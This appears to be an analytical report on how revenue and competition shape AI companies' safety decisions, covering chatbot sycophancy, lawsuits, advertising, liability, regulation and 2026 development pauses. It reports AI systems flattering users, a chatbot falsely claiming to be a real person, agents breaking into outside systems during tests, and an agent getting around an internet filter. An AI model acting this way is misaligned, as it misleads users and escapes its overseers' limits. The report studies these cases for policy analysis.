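| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | Public record | No | Ambiguous wording | No |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Admitted by the company | Yes, fear of falling behind | Unclear thresholds explain only part | Yes |

Three of the ten cases meet the test, and one of those depends on unnamed sources. Anthropic's case is the only one in which the company itself gave competition as a reason. That case would fail a stricter test that didn't count fear of falling behind when the company said safety was the reason for the fear.

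The other seven may still involve commercial pressure. Executives seldom write down that they shortened a test to protect sales, and outsiders learn of such decisions mainly through leaks. The three cases that do meet the criterion concern a team, a schedule and a promise. None of them involved a company releasing a model that its own testers are known to have judged too dangerous.

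## Has the need for revenue shaped how products treat their users?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its own testers thought the new version felt slightly off. The chatbot began to flatter users and agree with bad ideas, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is partly a commercial problem because people often like to hear that they are right, so a chatbot that pleases its customers may give them worse advice.

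### How approval turns into flattery

User approval affects a model during training and again just before release, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The scores that guide training combine several "reward signals", such as whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. Before releasing an update to everyone, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group and looking at their ratings and how much they use it.

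A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w in the total, the scores are:

Honest: 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

Flattering: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight w is above 0.4. An engineer who raises w from 0.35 to 0.45 may only want answers that people like better, but the model will now learn to flatter.

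Ratings from paid workers have the same bias. Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, and colleagues studied such ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, and that raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

### How much flattery do people want?

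Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

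The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the second chatbot was so harsh. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also compared agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones, with 3,285 participants. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased.

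In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

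Other experiments suggest that people don't want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some discussed them with an ordinary chatbot and others with one the researchers had made more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

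Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one OpenAI model on 398 people, who discussed politics with it or asked for comments on their emails. When a simulated user kept pushing for a false answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first gave true answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version. People nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. Two deliberately flattering versions got no better ratings than the default.

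These results are consistent if today's chatbots are already about as agreeable as most people want. A company would then lose approval by making its chatbot blunter and gain little by making it more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. People may want more comfort when they discuss a personal problem, as Ibrahim's participants did, than when they decide how to invest.

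A somewhat sycophantic chatbot can still be useful. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot mostly gave arguments for what the user was already inclined to do, yet it improved accuracy in tasks with a right answer. On average, it also moved people away from their first inclinations, which 82% of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected.

Users could correct for flattery if they noticed it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily told very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones when rating them for sycophancy. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that novices solving a problem with a sycophantic chatbot largely failed to notice the sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the chatbot's poor help.

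### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in early 2025. OpenAI's April update to it combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI later concluded that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

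The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but OpenAI hadn't told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers noticed a change in tone, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision.

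The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Over the weekend, users shared replies in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose between several personalities, though Ibrahim's evidence suggests that many would choose a flattering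 one.

The company's own account supports the claim that approval signals can produce flattery, although the company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account mentions revenue or a usage target.

### Targets for daily use

Journalists later reported how much OpenAI cared about usage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. OpenAI overruled concerns about the April model from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the investigation. A Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025) says that relying on user feedback had sharply increased ChatGPT's daily users, an increase that one person who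 worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, was less flattering. The company said that the model gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of cases on a targeted test, down from 14.5%. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it felt cold. OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

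In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. In December Altman followed with a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Journal.

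The Code Orange came six months after the April update, so it can't have caused the update. The memos show that OpenAI's leaders wanted more daily use and thought the chatbot's manner affected it, but no public document shows anyone accepting more flattery to reach the 5%. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that Altman also wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and able to handle more kinds of question. Those improvements would attract users without flattery. The code red even delayed a new source of revenue, since Altman told staff to put off work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

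### Users in crisis and the lawsuits

Most people who use a flattering chatbot aren't seriously harmed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress, but with so many users, even a rare failure can affect many people.

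Researchers don't yet know how often chatbots worsen people's mental health. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported on two studies from March 2025, which found that heavy users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But lonely people may simply use it more. In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* reported that the evidence that chatbots had made people lose touch with reality was still anecdotal.

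Families have sued several companies. The parents of Adam Raine, who died on 11 April 2025 at the age of 16, sued OpenAI that August. They argue that the company designed GPT-4o to make users depend on it. They later added that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about it instead of refusing. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The sycophantic update came two weeks after Adam died, so it played no part in his death.

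Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Like the Raines, these plaintiffs blame the rushed testing before GPT-4o's launch in 2024. To link the rushed testing to a death, they would have to show that longer testing would have found the problem. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and extra weeks of testing short conversations might not have revealed this. None of these cases had gone to trial by early 2026.

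The first prominent case was against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, said it had no role in designing the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements did not establish whether the product caused the deaths.

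### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to give false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about the passages on children, removed them, saying they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

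Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman told him it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on the way there and died of his injuries.

Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on this. A boring chatbot would attract fewer people for Meta to show advertisements to, so the complaint fits a commercial motive. But Reuters didn't report that Zuckerberg had asked for the rules on children or seen them.

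### Advertising in ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT carried ads, each extra message from a free user used OpenAI's computing power and brought in no direct revenue. Advertising changes this, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. OpenAI began testing it on 9 February 2026 for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

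OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would appear separately, with a label. It also said it would not sell users' data to advertisers, show advertisements to people it believed were under 18, or place them near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but this is hard for outsiders to check. The company could also have a goal for daily users without breaking that promise, since people can return more often without staying longer.

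Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no hidden purpose. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but feared that the company would later have strong financial reasons to override them. She thought some advertising could be acceptable with independent oversight.

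No published study appears to have measured whether advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a different design, in which some chatbots worked product recommendations into their replies. The 179 participants struggled to notice the advertising and rated replies with unlabelled advertisements more highly, but found the advertising manipulative when they learned about it. Researchers could test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often the answers recommend an advertiser's product.

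### Do business customers want something different?

Businesses can often check whether an AI product works. Programmers can test code, for example, and a judge may question a lawyer who files an invented citation. These customers lose money when a model agrees with their mistakes, so a company that earns mainly from them has more reason to make its models accurate. Competition for such customers has affected OpenAI, which missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

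Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertisements out of Claude. It argued that a company that sells advertising benefits from longer conversations, even though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this argument, because it was mocking chatbot advertisements in a Super Bowl commercial that week.

Anthropic's models sometimes flatter users, even though the company earns revenue from businesses. Programmers complained in 2025 that Claude Code kept telling them "You're absolutely right!", sometimes when they had made no claim. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including one of Anthropic's, and found that on average the models sided with users far more often than people did.

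Selling to businesses also creates bad incentives. Anthropic charges many customers by the amount of text, so it earns more from a long answer than a short one. When a manager asks staff which tool they like, they may name the most agreeable one. Some business customers run consumer apps themselves, and a firm that sells digital companions may want its users to feel flattered. The incentive to be accurate is probably strongest in work that customers can check, such as code, and weaker in advice. Nobody appears to have checked whether the sycophancy of a company's models varies with the share of its revenue that comes from businesses, though the 54 models Conlon and Schwardmann studied would be a good place to start.

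## What makes caution pay, and when have companies accepted its cost?

Customers who check an AI model's work give its developer a reason to get things right. Developers also have to think about their reputation, lawsuits, insurers and regulators. These pressures work fairly well against small, frequent harms that someone can trace to a product, but much less well against a rare disaster that falls mostly on strangers.

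### What customers reward

Dario Amodei has argued that safety helps sell AI, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Spending on Vercel, a platform for software developers, gives his claim some support. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that free-to-download models processed more than half of Vercel's AI text in August 2026, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers were clearly paying extra for Anthropic's models, though they may have been paying for Claude's skill at programming rather than its safety.

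Large customers can also demand better testing. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after release, and that withdrawing or retraining the model could then be expensive. A developer that expects to pay for this has a reason to test more thoroughly before release.

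But customers also reward companies for releasing new models quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic admits that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A bank wants a model that won't leak its files, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect a hospital from hackers.

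### Reputation

A single accident can ruin a company. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, part of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, while Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept expanding.

AI companies may not be able to distance themselves from a rival's accident in this way. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a careful company suffers for a careless one's mistakes, its own care protects it less. American nuclear operators faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident in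 1979, and within months set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The AI industry's nearest equivalent, the Frontier Model Forum, funds research and helps its members share information but doesn't inspect them.

So far, customers have been forgiving. OpenAI's revenue surged when it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack did little harm to most ChatGPT users, so a worse incident might cost OpenAI far more.

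### Liability

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue for the year, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The authors could show which books it had copied, and copyright law sets damages for each work. A cyberattack victim would find it much harder to prove that a particular model helped the attacker and that its developer had been careless.

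Even a certain court victory couldn't cost a company more than it owns, so its expected cost is:

chance of the accident × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $15 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its listing, the savings are:

For everyone: 0.01% × $15 trillion = $1.5 billion

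For the company: 0.01% × $1.5 trillion = $0.15 billion

The precaution is worth taking, but the company would lose money on it. If the disaster would cost only $1 trillion, the company would take all of the harm into account. A start-up worth $5 billion would count one three-thousandth of the $15 trillion in harm.

### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge a careless developer more, make it pay the first part of any loss, inspect its work or refuse to cover it. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when an insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which he says didn't fund the research.

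Trout sets two conditions for insurance to make companies more careful. First, something must already be making them too careless, such as competition, hope of a government bailout, overconfident founders or an inability to pay for the worst accidents. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to correct the problem. Insurers that compete for business may charge too little or accept superficial compliance, and some have helped customers hide information.

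Trout finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety where catastrophes would harm people other than the customer. He proposes a law requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single "mutual" insurer that they would own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to watch them. The law would forbid a developer from relying on a "pure captive", an insurer it owns that covers nobody else. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive.

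Insurers may not be able to cover such large losses. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Anthropic also says that the market for AI insurance is young and that cover for some liabilities may not be available on reasonable terms, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, a Spanish-language article.

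American nuclear law caps liability to deal with a similar problem. If one reactor has a serious accident, the operators of all the others must contribute, and their contributions and ordinary insurance together provide about $16 billion. An AI pool of that size would cover roughly 0.1% of the $15 trillion disaster. It could still make AI safer if the insurer inspected its members well, but the members would have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

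### Regulation and its penalties

Laws can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. The table shows some of the main duties and the largest fines.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
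| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois' law on AI therapy | Don't offer therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |

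For a frontier developer, the American fines are tiny. The European fine can be larger, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, which lags behind current revenue at a fast-growing company. For a violation punished in 2026, Anthropic would owe at most 3% of $4.6 billion, or about $138 million, which is less than a day's revenue at its recent pace.

The European Commission can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the EU market, which would cost a developer far more than the fine. In the United States, an investigation may deter companies more than the penalties do, because it can expose internal documents. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

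### Spending to shape the rules

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence these laws. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national regulation in place of state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

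Companies lobby over liability as well. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported a proposed Illinois law that would shield frontier developers from lawsuits over some disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. A developer would be protected if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

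In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This doesn't necessarily conflict with its support for the Illinois bill, because a company can want both clear rules and protection from lawsuits once it has followed them. Anthropic's support for stricter rules also partly fits its commercial interests, since it already does much of what they would require.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

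In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to most customers for at least several weeks. By June the model had two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Fable has since become one of Anthropic's main products.

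The decision probably cost less than it seems. Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted such a large model. Many of the chosen organisations were already major customers or suppliers, and the announcement drew worldwide attention to Claude's abilities. The security reason is still convincing, because a tool that finds unknown flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them.

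### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to change its mind and threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, so Anthropic knew that refusing could be expensive.

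President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon imposed the designation Hegseth had threatened. The contract was worth only about five days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The designation was far more serious, because it let the government stop its contractors from using Claude too. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

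The refusal also had benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the deadline, faced a backlash, and Sam Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Some OpenAI and Google employees later supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic's revenue still grew 145% in the second quarter, though nobody knows how much faster it might have grown without the dispute.

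The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they accepted the government's argument that Anthropic could manipulate Claude because it trains the model and could send updates. The law firm warns that federal contractors who use Claude still face legal risks.

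Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

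Two days later Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which went beyond the two limits the company had described. Anthropic's shares fell that morning, but investors were also worried about insiders selling. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

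Commercial motives only partly explain Anthropic's refusal. A reputation for principle helps the company attract customers and researchers, but in February it couldn't have counted on those gains, and the government had threatened a very large loss. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle above revenue. It doesn't show that the company will slow its AI development, since the dispute was about how a customer could use Claude. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development the same week.

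### The pauses of 2026

The first pauses followed two incidents that became public in July. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused more work in late September, after an agent in training got around an internet filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

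The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and press reports. Much of the affected training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Company | What it stopped or withheld | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
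| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Meta | A new Muse model | Not disclosed |

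OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of these. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, each month without it cost:

5% × $50 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $0.2 billion

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by late November, so customers waited at most about two months for a newer model. The missing release may be part of why OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn.

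OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. It hopes to list its shares in 2027. An agent that ignores its limits could damage a customer's systems, and a second attack on an outside company would have been hard to explain to the senators already investigating the first. The pauses show that a developer will give up weeks of training and some revenue after a serious incident, when stopping also protects the company, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a forecast.

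Anthropic seems to have lost less from its pause, which affected only some of its training. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing the pause.

Meta's case is the hardest to judge. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed the model over safety and security concerns, but no outsider has confirmed the reason, and companies also delay models that aren't good enough. Meta can also wait more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because of its advertising income.

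### Executives' calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei, who had signed the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate their pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

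None of these executives promised to slow down alone. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company accepts embedded evaluators but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. That may be meant to reassure investors, who would be unlikely to welcome a promise to give up revenue.

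Some observers suspect that calls for a slowdown serve a commercial purpose. Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic's June report on AI systems that build their successors, which called for a slower pace or a temporary pause, came out days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Warnings can make a company's technology sound more powerful, and a slowdown for everyone would help whoever is ahead. But Amodei had warned about these dangers for years before the filing, so the timing is weak evidence that he was insincere.

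Anthropic's usual reason for not stopping alone is that less careful rivals would take the lead. A LessWrong post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, objects that this ignores how governments might react. It notes that after Mythos appeared, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. A pause by a leading company could alarm governments even more. However, an official's call for an institute is far from a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic would lose customers while it waited for one.

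### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator inside a company can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, which an outsider with a week's access can't do. But the company controls the evaluator's access and may also pay the evaluator. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published full terms on who will pay its embedded evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish.

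An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much these details can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result can't be attributed to payment alone. AI evaluators would also have a harder job because they have no agreed limit to measure against.

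Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't punish a company that breaks it. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as is normal for financial accounts, the auditor will have a reason not to upset its client.

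### How far antitrust law limits an agreement

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have fewer models to choose from and might pay more. A court could treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

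Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

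Most other safety cooperation is easier to defend under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety research and setting technical standards. None of these requires companies to agree on prices or release dates. But Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage even legal cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024, the same year the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

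Companies have several lawful ways to slow down. Each can decide on its own to wait and say so publicly, and its rivals can independently do the same. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows development, because the Constitution protects lobbying and obeying such a law isn't conspiracy. The Defense Production Act, a national security law, lets companies make some voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers could hire the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause certain work if one model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Without government approval, that arrangement could still face an antitrust challenge.
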